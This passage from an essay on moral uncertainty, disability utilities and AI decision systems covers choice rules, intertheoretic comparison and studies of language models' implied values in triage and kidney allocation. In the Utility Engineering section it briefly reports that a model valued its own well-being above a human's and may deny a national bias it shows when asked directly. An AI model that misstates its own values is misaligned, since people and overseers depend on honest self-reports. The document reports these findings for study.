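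On what we can call the cost view, the condition lowers well-being by 0.1 a year, so P is worth 100 × 50 × 0.1 = 500 healthy years. On the no-cost view it lowers well-being by nothing, and P is worth 0. Q is worth 150 on both views. (The no-cost view goes further than the mere-difference view, whose defenders accept that prejudice can make a disabled person's life go worse.)

### Three rules for choosing

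The simplest rule, which philosophers call "My Favourite Theory", is to act on the moral view in which one has the highest credence. Under this rule, with only these two views, the official should fund P if her credence in the cost view is above 0.5.

Under "My Favourite Option", she chooses whichever programme is most likely to be right. With two views, this gives the same result as following the most probable view, but with more views it may not, because several views can support the same programme.

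The remaining rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. She multiplies each programme's value on each view by her credence in that view, and adds the results. If her credence in the cost view is c, P is worth 500c and Q is worth 150, so she should fund P if c is above 0.3.

The table shows how the rules come apart. The costs are losses of well-being per year.

| Her credences | Favourite theory | Favourite option | Expected choiceworthiness |
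|---|---|---|---|
| 60% no cost, 40% a cost of 0.1 | Q | Q | P (200 against 150) |
| 40% no cost, 35% a cost of 0.1, 25% a cost of 0.05 | Q | P | P (237.5 against 150) |
| 40% no cost, 60% a cost of 0.04 | P | P | Q (120 against 150) |

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) against the rule of following one's favourite theory, because the result depends on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose the official has a credence of 0.6 in the cost view and funds P. She then notices that she is undecided between costs of 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12, and gives each a credence of 0.2. The no-cost view, at 0.4, is now her favourite, so she must switch to Q, although P is better on all three versions of the cost view. Johan Gustafsson defended the rule but later abandoned it because it can lead a person to make a series of choices that, on every view she takes seriously, is worse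 in expectation than another series open to her.

Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the problem of dividing theories but ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a moral version of Jackson's drug case. A doctor has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne a welfare of 50 or Charlotte a welfare of 100, and half each would give both of them 49. The example assumes that Anne would survive with a disability that halves her welfare. The doctor thinks two views are equally likely, that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it counts for nothing. Splitting the drug has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, compared with 50 for giving it all to either patient. Yet splitting it is slightly wrong on both views, so a doctor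 following either of the other rules would never do it.

Expected choiceworthiness also treats moral doubt the same way as doubt about facts. The official may not know whether she is unsure what living with the condition is like or unsure whether the things it prevents matter to how well a life goes. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could choose a programme.

### A view with no common unit

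Suppose the official also takes seriously the view that spending public money to eliminate the condition wrongs the people who live with it. This view forbids P and permits Q. Her credences are 45% in the cost view, 35% in the no-cost view and 20% in the prohibition. Her favourite theory, the cost view, supports P, but by her credences Q is more likely to be right, at 55%.

To find the expected choiceworthiness of P, she needs to know how bad the wrong would be in healthy years. Call that number x, and assume that Q is still worth 150 on the prohibition view. P is then worth

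0.45 × 500 + 0.35 × 0 − 0.2x = 225 − 0.2x

This is more than 150 only if x is below 375. But people who hold the prohibition view have no reason to choose a particular value for x. They think P is wrong and Q is not, and would rank the programmes in the same order whether x was 10 or 10,000. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

The 0.3 threshold for the two original views already relied on a comparison of this kind, because the calculation assumed that a healthy year has the same value on both views. That seems reasonable when the views differ on a single question. Several philosophers have tried to extend this "common ground" approach by finding something two theories agree on and using it as the unit.

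The method can fail even for closely related theories. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a utilitarian values a life of t years at t and a prioritarian values it at √t. Extending a life from 16 years to 25 is worth 9 to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. Extending a life from 64 years to 73 is also worth 9 to the utilitarian, but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. The two agree in both cases that saving two such people is twice as good as saving one, but the exchange rate still differs between the cases. The prohibition gives even less basis for comparison, because agreeing that three saved lives are worth 150 does not settle how bad it is to wrong somebody.

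MacAskill and colleagues think that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass, and that all moral theories are about it. On this "universal scale" approach, there are many prohibition views that forbid the same acts but differ in how seriously wrong they take those acts to be. The official should divide her 20% among them. If she gives 15% to a version on which the wrong is as bad as losing 100 healthy years and 5% to one on which it is as bad as losing 1,000, P is worth 225 − 15 − 50 = 160 and she should fund it. If she gives each version 10%, P is worth 115 and she should fund Q. Shifting five percentage points from one version to the other reverses the decision, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the versions rank every possible act in the same way, so one may doubt that they are different theories.

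### Giving each view an equal say

If two moral views have no common unit, one could instead rescale them so that each has as much influence as its credence warrants. In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising their ranges, so that the best available option on each view scores, say, 1 and the worst scores 0.

When P and Q are the only options, this keeps only their order on each view. P scores 1 on the cost view and 0 on the no-cost view, and Q scores the reverse, so the official again chooses the option most likely to be right. Adding a third option changes the scores. If she could also fund neither programme, an option worth 0, then Q would score 0.3 on the cost view instead of 0, and she would need a higher credence in the cost view to prefer P.

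MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a view spreads its values across all the options. They argue that a view on which every option is equally good would never influence a decision, so a view's influence depends on how far it is from that uniform view. Equal variances put all the views at the same distance from it.

| How the official compares the views | Credence in the cost view needed to fund P | The same, if she could also fund neither |
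|---|---|---|
| Healthy years as a common unit | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Equal ranges | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Equal variances | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Funding Q is always at least as good as funding neither programme, yet adding the option of funding neither can change which programme she should choose. At a credence of 0.52, she should fund P if P and Q are her only options, but Q if she could also fund neither. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this kind of result. They would use equal variances only where no real comparison between the views exists, so they could keep the threshold of 0.3 for the cost and no-cost views.

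Calculating the ranges or variances over every possible option, instead of only the available ones, would stop the threshold from moving. But on many utilitarian views there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, so there is no range to equalise. Equal ranges also give too much influence to views that sort acts into two classes. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and a 99% credence in a utilitarian view whose upper limit is the value of saving ten billion lives. With equal ranges, she should not lie to a murderer to save her family, and lowering her credence in the ban to 0.000001% would not change that. Equal variances reduce this effect, but with infinitely many possible options, one has to decide how much weight each gets in the variance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts there is a principled way to do it.

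The prohibition may only rank the options, without giving numbers that can be rescaled. For views like this, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule from voting theory, under which an option gains a point for each option it beats and loses a point for each that beats it. With only P and Q, this again amounts to adding up credences, so P's 500 healthy years would count no more in its favour than 151 would.

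### A parliament of moral views

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates bargain, and the decision-maker does what they agree on. Delegates for a view with few seats can then win on the questions that matter most to them by conceding others.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a mathematical version that uses John Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose the official can divide the money, and gives the cost view and the no-cost view a credence of 0.5 each. If P gets a share s and the benefits are proportional to spending, the result is worth 150 + 350s on the cost view and 150 − 150s on the no-cost view. Nash's solution is the share that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible, compared with what they would get if they failed to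 agree. If failure means that neither programme gets any money, the product is

(150 + 350s) × (150 − 150s)

and it is largest when s is about 0.29. Multiplying all the values on one view by 1,000 would multiply the product by 1,000 without changing the best share, so the two sides do not need a common unit.

The answer depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If a coin toss would then decide which side gets all the money, each side could refuse any division worse than the coin toss, and the only division acceptable to both is half each. No actual parliament exists to settle whether 29% or 50% is right. Bargaining also does not deal easily with the prohibition, since a delegate who thinks any spending on P is forbidden has no reason to accept a smaller share as a compromise.

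### Whether moral doubt should matter at all

Some philosophers conclude that the search for a rule is misguided. They defend externalism, the view that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her evidence about other facts, but not on her beliefs about morality. On this view, if the no-cost view is true, the official ought to fund Q even if she is 90% sure that the condition lowers well-being. Brian Hedden accepts externalism because he thinks nobody can solve the problem of comparing theories.

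Brian Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like her patients' welfare or keeping her promises. He thinks someone who hedges between moral theories cares instead about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, and he regards this as a fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares both about these particular things and about doing what is right. If she becomes convinced that something she does is wrong, that should change what else she cares about. They also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly. The official could likewise avoid P because it might be unjust to disabled people, without caring about rightness for its own sake.

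Elizabeth Harman objects that if moral beliefs affected what a person ought to do, someone who sincerely held terrible moral beliefs would have an excuse for acting on them. She thinks such moral ignorance is no excuse. But we can ask what it makes sense for a person to do given her doubts without implying that she is blameless. For example, a racist doctor may act consistently with his beliefs and still deserve blame for having them.

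Moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise, but that does not rule out assigning probabilities to moral claims. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who does not know the thousandth digit of π can reasonably pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is 7.

Externalists also have trouble explaining why a person in doubt should think further. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that the doctor with the vial could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought hard about whether chimpanzee welfare counts. It seems obvious that she should buy it, but only her uncertainty gives her a reason to. If only human welfare counts, the best course is to keep the $5 and give Anne the drug, and if chimpanzee welfare counts equally, it is to keep the $5 and give Charlotte the drug.

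The official may also not know whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or follow her favourite theory. A rule for choosing between these rules would raise the same question again, and Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal. Andrew Sepielli replies that it can be better to take account of some of one's doubts than none, even if one can never deal with them all. The regress is also harmless in some cases. For example, if the official considers only the cost and no-cost views and her credence in the cost view is 0.7, she should fund P on every method in the table above.

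### When a tiny credence takes over

Multiplying by credence gives influence to views that hardly anyone believes, if enough is at stake. Suppose the official has a credence of about 0.6 in the cost view, so that P is worth 300 and Q 150. If she also gives a credence of one in a thousand to the view that P would be a wrong as bad as losing a million healthy years, the expected value of P falls by 1,000, and Q now has the higher expected value.

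If the wrong is infinitely bad, any credence above zero has the same effect. But she would then almost certainly have to give a tiny credence to the opposite view, that failing to prevent the condition is infinitely wrong. Both programmes would have an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation could not compare them. She could avoid this by giving such views a credence of exactly zero, but MacAskill and colleagues object that no future evidence could then change her mind.

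They point out that the same difficulty arises with factual uncertainty, for example with a tiny probability of an infinitely good afterlife, and expect one solution to cover both. They also suggest treating an absolute prohibition as a ranking without numerical values and using the Borda rule, which keeps the prohibition from overwhelming everything else. That works for infinite wrongs, but not for a view that treats the wrong as finite and enormous.

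One could ignore credences below some level, such as one in a thousand. But any level is arbitrary, and the ignored risks add up, as in the case of the two skiers. Putting an upper limit on moral value also works, but it leads to the extreme caution described earlier when values are near the limit.

There is also an argument for letting small probabilities of enormous benefits influence decisions. Suppose a service can either give one extra year of life to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one in a million chance of giving all of them 1.1 extra years. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would gain more from the second policy, so it gives everyone better prospects, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this alongside an opposing argument. If no probability is too small to matter, some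 gambles are better than every one of their possible results, and people who accept this will sometimes give something up to avoid information. Neither argument is generally accepted. If a credence of one in a thousand decides an official's budget, she should at least report that it did.

### Choosing with a range of utilities

If the official concludes that no single number for the condition is defensible, because lives with and without it may be impossible to rank, she can use a set of numbers. MacAskill and colleagues propose a cautious rule for such cases, under which one option is better than another only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on every acceptable way of filling in the missing comparisons.

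If any utility loss between 0.05 and 0.1 is acceptable, P is worth between 250 and 500, so it beats Q across the whole range. If any loss between 0 and 0.1 is acceptable, P is worth between 0 and 500, and neither programme beats the other across the whole range.

Two familiar rules for choosing between P and Q then give opposite answers. Choosing the option with the better worst case favours Q, which is worth at least 150 healthy years, while P may be worth nothing. Minimising the largest possible regret favours P. If she funds P and the condition does not lower utility, she loses 150 healthy years compared with funding Q. If she funds Q and the condition lowers utility by 0.1, she loses 350 compared with funding P.

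For the deaf baby discussed earlier, any utility between 0.9 and 1.05 was acceptable for the deaf life. With a 2% risk of death, the operation had an expected utility of 0.98. Both methods recommend operating at that risk, because operating has the better worst case (0.98 against 0.9) and the smaller maximum regret (0.07 against 0.08). At a 4% risk, they give different answers. Parents who find neither method compelling may reasonably decide on other grounds, such as which life they are better able to support.

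When neither of two options is better, a person may choose either, but a series of such choices can leave them with a worse option than the one they started with. Suppose the service plans to fund a slightly improved version of Q that also pays for three families' travel. It switches to P, and later from P to the ordinary version of Q. Each switch is permissible because neither option is better than the other, but the service ends up with a worse plan than its original one. To avoid this, officials need to remember what they have already turned down.

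Break-even analysis finds how large the disputed number would have to be to change the decision. P and Q are equally good when 5,000 times the yearly utility loss equals 150, so the break-even loss is 0.03. An official who is torn between 0.05 and 0.2 does not need to choose between them, because both are above 0.03. If the only alternative is that the condition causes no loss, P and Q are equally good when her credence is 0.6 in a loss of 0.05, 0.3 in a loss of 0.1 or 0.15 in a loss of 0.2. Colleagues who disagree about disability may find it easier to agree on whether the loss is above or below 0.03 than on an exact figure.

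### Learning more and keeping options open

If the official's credence in the cost view is 0.4, funding P has an expected value of 200. Suppose she could first find out for certain which view is right. She would fund P if the condition had a cost and Q if it did not, so her expected result would be

0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 150 = 290

Learning the answer is therefore worth up to 90 healthy years. At a credence of 0.9 it would be worth only 15, because she would probably fund P anyway, and information that could not change her choice has no value for the decision.

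MacAskill and colleagues apply this method to a foundation with $10 million to spend on either preventing malaria or getting hens out of cages. Its leader has a 99% credence that the hens' conditions don't matter morally and a 1% credence that a year out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a QALY. Given these credences, preventing malaria is the better choice, but finding out which view is true would be worth 37,000 QALYs, or $3.7 million at the foundation's cost of $100 per QALY.

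No inquiry can settle a moral question with certainty, and less reliable evidence is worth less. Suppose the official could commission a year of discussion with people who have the condition, their families and philosophers, and that the discussion had an 80% chance of supporting the true view, whichever it is. She would then follow its conclusion, and her expected result would be 244 healthy years, a gain of 44 instead of the 90 she would gain from certainty. The 80% is a guess, since there is no record of how often such discussions reach the moral truth.

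Waiting can also lose healthy years. If a year's delay would lose ten of them whichever programme she chose, it would still be worth waiting for that discussion, since the expected result would be 234, compared with 200 if she decided now. But if the three people whom Q would save will die within the year, only P will be left to fund, and learning that the condition does not make life worse will come too late to help them. The expected result of waiting is then 190, so she should decide now. If next year's budget could still pay for P, she has a good reason to fund Q first.

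## Giving the calculation to a machine

A computer program could do all of the official's arithmetic, but it would still need a number for how much the condition reduces the well-being of the people who have it. In some systems, designers enter this number, along with the moral views and a credence for each. In others, someone asks a large language model, a program trained to predict text, what to do. The model's recommendations can imply a utility for life with a disability even though nobody entered one.

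### A robot with two moral views

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a firefighting robot, FROBO, in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. FROBO can save only one of two rooms. One holds scarce insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts, and the other holds an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours saving the insulin, and 0.4 in a duty to help anyone in immediate danger, which favours saving the patient.

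Szabo and Modgil adjust these credences to the situation before calculating expected choiceworthiness. FROBO has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so they give utilitarianism's judgement of the left room a reliability of 0.1. One of their methods caps the credence in utilitarianism at that figure. The credences are then 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the duty, which become 0.2 and 0.8 when rescaled to sum to 1. For the right room, where the consequences are clear, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

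Utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while the duty scores them 0 and 3. The left room's expected choiceworthiness is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. It would have done so even without the adjustment, because the left room's expected choiceworthiness would have been only 0.6. The adjustment would have changed the decision if the duty had scored the right room 1 instead of 3. The left room would then have been ahead by 0.6 to 0.4 before the adjustment and behind by 0.2 to 0.4 after it. Szabo and Modgil leave open how to choose such scores, so the problem of comparing moral theories remains.

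Their approach can also select an option that every view ranks lower. In a variation of the example, the second view is a mixed form of utilitarianism that follows rules where it has them, and both views prefer the left room. The adjustment, which here multiplies credences by reliabilities, produces different credences for each room.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (credence × score) | 0.6 × 1 | 0.13 × 0 |
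| Mixed view (credence × score) | 0.4 × 4 | 0.87 × 3 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

FROBO goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the total, and they do not consider it a fault. It seems to be one, since the right room wins only because the view that gives both rooms higher scores has more influence over the right room's total. FROBO's uncertainty is also about a fact, whether the blockade will end. A designer could represent that uncertainty with probabilities and leave the credences unchanged, and then an option that ranks lower on every view could never win.

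### Planning to avoid regret

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for taking the insulin.

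Besides comparing these totals, their program uses a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, which comes from Sven Ove Hansson, the critic of adding up risks and benefits across people. The program goes through every possible outcome of a plan and checks whether the plan would then look like a mistake. Under a given moral theory, a plan looks like a mistake if another plan could have led to something better and also had better prospects beforehand. If only deaths matter, waiting looks like a mistake in the 84% of cases where Hal dies, while taking the insulin never does, even when it fails. A strict rule against stealing reverses the result, and taking the insulin looks like a mistake whatever happens. The program picks the plan with the lowest total probability of looking like a mistake, summed over all the theories.

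People can also tell the program to rank one theory above another, and in a longer version of the case this ranking determined the decision. When Hal's and Carla's lives ranked equally, the program chose to take the insulin. When Carla's life ranked first, Hal had to wait at home, and when Hal's ranked first, any chance of saving him justified the risk to her. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice and ranking of theories to owners, regulators and the people affected, who may well disagree.

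The program would also accept different utilities for different lives. Suppose Hal has a disability, and a designer counts his death as −10u, where u is his health-state utility. Waiting then has an expected utility of −8.4u, and taking the insulin has −2.5u − 2.5. If u is below about 0.42, waiting has the higher expected utility, though Hal will probably die as a result. This is Harris's double jeopardy, and the program would not flag it.

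### Options that a program has to rank

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that programs built to find the best option cannot detect when two options are impossible to rank. Many of these programs score each option on several objectives, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Every option gets a single total, so the program always produces a ranking.

Other programs list every option that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Wang's example is a study of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules and recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and how far the organs travelled. They could discard any rule that another rule beat, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. But such a list does not show which choices are hard. If one rule saved a hundred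 more lives than another and moved each liver one kilometre further, both could be on the list, though almost everyone would find the choice between them easy.

Wang suggests giving a program several reasonable sets of weights and letting it decide only when they all give the same answer. With the range of 0.9 to 1.05 used earlier for the deaf baby's life, the program would advise against the operation at a 20% risk of death and report a hard choice at 2%. Somebody still has to set the range, and if a designer narrowed it to between 0.9 and 0.95, the program would recommend operating at a 2% risk instead of reporting a hard choice.

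Wang has not built such a system and accepts that it would be slower and more expensive. It would also be unsuitable for a self-driving car that has to act at once. People sometimes settle a hard choice by thinking about it until they care more about one objective. A program could do the same only if its designers let it change its own objectives, and Wang is unsure whether they should.

### Exchange rates between lives

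With a language model, researchers have to infer the utilities from its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible states of the world and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each option. They then found the utilities that best fitted the choices, using the formula

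P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the formula behind the Global Burden of Disease weights. The fit was better for larger models, and the largest had circular preferences in less than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems that nobody designed.

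To compare lives, they fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of lives at which their curves give the same utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives were equal to one Japanese life. Another comparison, in QALYs, put the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny favouring one country's people if someone asks it directly.

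An exchange rate of ten to one can come from a slight bias as well as an extreme one. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e to the power of (the difference in b ÷ a). With a difference of 0.23, one life is worth about 1.26 of the other if a is 1, and about ten if a is 0.1. A low a means that the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices. Numbers also hardly affected the choices of the Europeans who compared health programmes for Haagsma and colleagues, and nobody concluded that they cared ten times as much about one disease as another.

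It is also unclear how stable such results are. If each question is asked with the options in both orders, a model that always answers "A" will choose each option half the time, which looks the same as indifference. The format also doesn't let a model answer that two groups of lives matter equally. Mazeika and colleagues ran robustness checks on their method, but other research has found that small changes in wording can substantially alter a model's answers. Wang objects that studies of this kind assume that any two options can be ranked or are equal. Wang also doubts that a language model is choosing at all, rather than predicting what someone who had to choose would say.

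The fitted utilities do predict some other behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. The national exchange rates do not measure how a model would compare people with and without a disability. A researcher could test this by asking the model a person trade-off question, but the answer would be open to the same doubts.

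### Two studies of who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. In 14 scenarios the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. People chose against the majority in 17% of their answers, and the models did so in 0.2% to 6%. When the researchers added a coin-flip option, people used it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did.

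Two DeepSeek models always gave the kidney to the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always gave it to the lighter drinker, regardless of the patients' other differences. People usually put age before drinking, but some chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. The models' choices resemble what Griffin called trumping, although a calculation that gave one attribute enough weight would produce the same choices.

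In harder cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add and to the hours the patient would work afterwards. Both factors could count against disabled patients. A woman whose disability limits her to part-time work could be passed over for a kidney even if her description never mentions the disability.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, seem to have found the opposite about coin tosses. They tested 19 versions of 12 newer models, running some both with and without extended reasoning. The choice was between giving a kidney to a patient who had damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs and giving it to one who had not. Models and people gave almost the same rating for how responsible the first patient was for his behaviour, at 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 68% of people gave the kidney to the second patient,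 compared with 9% of answers from reasoning models and 25% from the rest. Most of the models' remaining answers were to decide at random. The models also rated choosing by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 out of 7.

The models' answers were therefore consistent, because they assigned responsibility to the patient but rejected it as a basis for deciding who gets treated. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier study to the design of the cases. Their two patients were medically alike and differed only in a factor the models did not use to choose between them. Changing "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" made no difference. If their explanation is right, the effect of a disability on a model's choice depends on whether the model treats it like past drinking, which it ignores, or like expected benefit, which it counts.

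### Where doctors disagree

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. They put each case ten times to 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and once to each of 25 American doctors. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same recommendation. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the 50 cases, and they were no less consistent in cases that divided the doctors.

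Each doctor answered only once, so a single doctor might be just as consistent. But patients see different doctors and can ask for a second opinion, whereas one model may advise many people. The models' written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides and then gave the same recommendation as before, so a balanced explanation doesn't show that the decision was close.

Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight four values carried in each model's recommendations: the patient's wishes, the patient's good, avoiding harm and justice. The patient's wishes carried 44% of the weight for the doctors as a group, but only 6% to 13% for four of the models. A disabled patient who rates her own life highly has reason to worry about such a model. But the exact percentages are uncertain, because they depend on which values the researchers thought each recommendation served. When other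 doctors relabelled the cases, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models.

### A hidden utility in emergency triage

A recommendation can be wrong because the probability is wrong or because the utilities are. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two for patients who might need emergency care. They asked each model how likely it was that a patient needed it and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. If missing an emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, a model should send the patient when the probability is above

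1 ÷ (1 + R)

The threshold is about 9% when R is 10 and 50% when R is 1. Comparing a model's probabilities with its recommendations therefore shows which R it appears to be using.

An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, missed more than half of emergencies. Yamin and colleagues tested the model reportedly behind it, GPT-5-mini, and found that it was good at telling which cases were more urgent. When they told it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it sent roughly 50% more emergencies to hospital without making more unnecessary referrals. They could not test the service itself, and the hidden utilities do not explain all of its errors. GPT-5-mini's default R also differed from those of other models, and defaults changed with the amount of reasoning a model did. Two hospitals with similar software could therefore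 apply different values without knowing it.

Models do not always follow the utilities stated in their instructions. GPT-5.4 followed them closely. The recommendations of Claude models shifted in the right direction but not far enough, and those of some small models without reasoning hardly changed. A health service that writes its own disability utility into the instructions should therefore check that the recommendations reflect it.

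### Language models as survey respondents

Asking a language model to value health states would be faster and cheaper than interviewing thousands of people, but the kidney studies suggest that its answers would vary too little. Suppose 70% of people would give a condition a utility of 0.6 in a time trade-off, and 30% would refuse to give up any time, which counts as a utility of 1. The average is 0.72. A model that always gave the most common answer would give an average of 0.6, which over ten years would understate the value of keeping someone with the condition alive by 1.2 QALYs.

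Training language models on people's real answers improves their predictions, but only to a point. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, which made it about as accurate as a simple decision tree that needs much less computation. Training also made the models flip coins more often, but mostly in cases where the people had not.

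Mazeika and colleagues went further and simulated a whole panel. They used American census data to create profiles of imaginary citizens, had a model answer for them, and used the answers to change another model's utilities, which reduced that model's political bias. If such a panel set the utility of a disability, the result would be a model's guess about what people with those profiles would say. Even a perfect guess would reproduce the public's tendency to rate many conditions lower than patients do.

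In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had one OpenAI model play six characters debating how to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. One character was a disability-rights advocate whose principles came from a United Nations convention and British equality law. A second panel had a Kantian and a lawyer in place of a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. The arguments and who voted with whom changed, but both panels favoured the same policy. The advocate sat on both, so the experiment does not show what difference that character made. A hospital committee might use such a debate to find arguments it had overlooked, but no disabled person took part in this one.

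### Rules that forbid the weighing

Lawmakers can also forbid a machine to use certain facts. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 guidelines for automated driving. In one guideline, the commission prohibited distinguishing between people by personal characteristics, including age, sex and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2021 Germany wrote the ban on weighing personal characteristics into its road traffic law.

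Such a rule removes the need for a disability utility, but disability can still affect the probabilities. Suppose a car must hit one of two people. The first would have a 40% chance of dying and the second, because of a brittle-bone condition, an 80% chance. A program that minimised expected deaths would steer towards the first. This protects the disabled person because the program takes account of her condition. In intensive care, the same reasoning usually works against disabled patients, because a lower chance of survival counts against them. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide whether it bans only judgements about whose life is worth more or also predictions based on a person's body.

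The German rule suits cars because a driver has no reason to ask about a pedestrian's health. A hospital has to consider its patients' conditions, so American law is narrower. It bans discounting the value of extending a disabled person's life, even when a program does the discounting.

### Checks for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a system of either kind can start by changing only the disability utility. For the operation with a 10% risk of death, the recommendation from an expected-utility calculation should change at a utility of 0.9. If the system gives the same advice at 0.7 and 0.95, it is not using the number.

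If the system has no stated utility, the reviewer can infer one by varying the risk. Suppose a model recommends the operation up to a 15% risk of death and advises against it above that. Its recommendations imply a utility of about 0.85 for life with the impairment, or somewhat less if they also reflect extra caution about death. This is a standard gamble with the model as the respondent, and the reviewer can compare the result with the utilities reported by people who have the impairment.

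Another check is to vary the descriptions. In the choice between Carol and Daniel, the reviewer can give the disability to Daniel instead of Carol, reverse the order in which they appear, and replace the name of the condition with a plain account of what each patient can do. Some answers will change by chance. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their cases, 3% of decisions changed, and rewording them changed fewer than 9%. If moving the disability from one patient to the other changes far more decisions than that, the disability is affecting the outcome. The reviewer should then find out whether the cause is a prediction about survival or a lower value placed on the disabled patient's life.

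The developer should be able to say whether the system's values came from the public, patients, a panel of experts or nobody in particular. As with the embryo indices, a single score can hide weights that the people affected would dispute. If the model learned its values from text, the hospital should supply and defend values of its own.

Finally, the reviewer can test a case where the answer depends on a disputed number. If the impairment's utility is known only to lie between 0.85 and 0.95, a good system would explain that the choice depends on whether it is above or below 0.9, and leave the decision to the patient or her doctor. Language models usually don't do this. When Chandak and colleagues stopped telling models that they had to choose, about 99% of the answers still recommended one option. The reviewer should also try a range of 0.5 to 0.7, where every value favours operating, to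 check that the system doesn't simply refer every case to a doctor.
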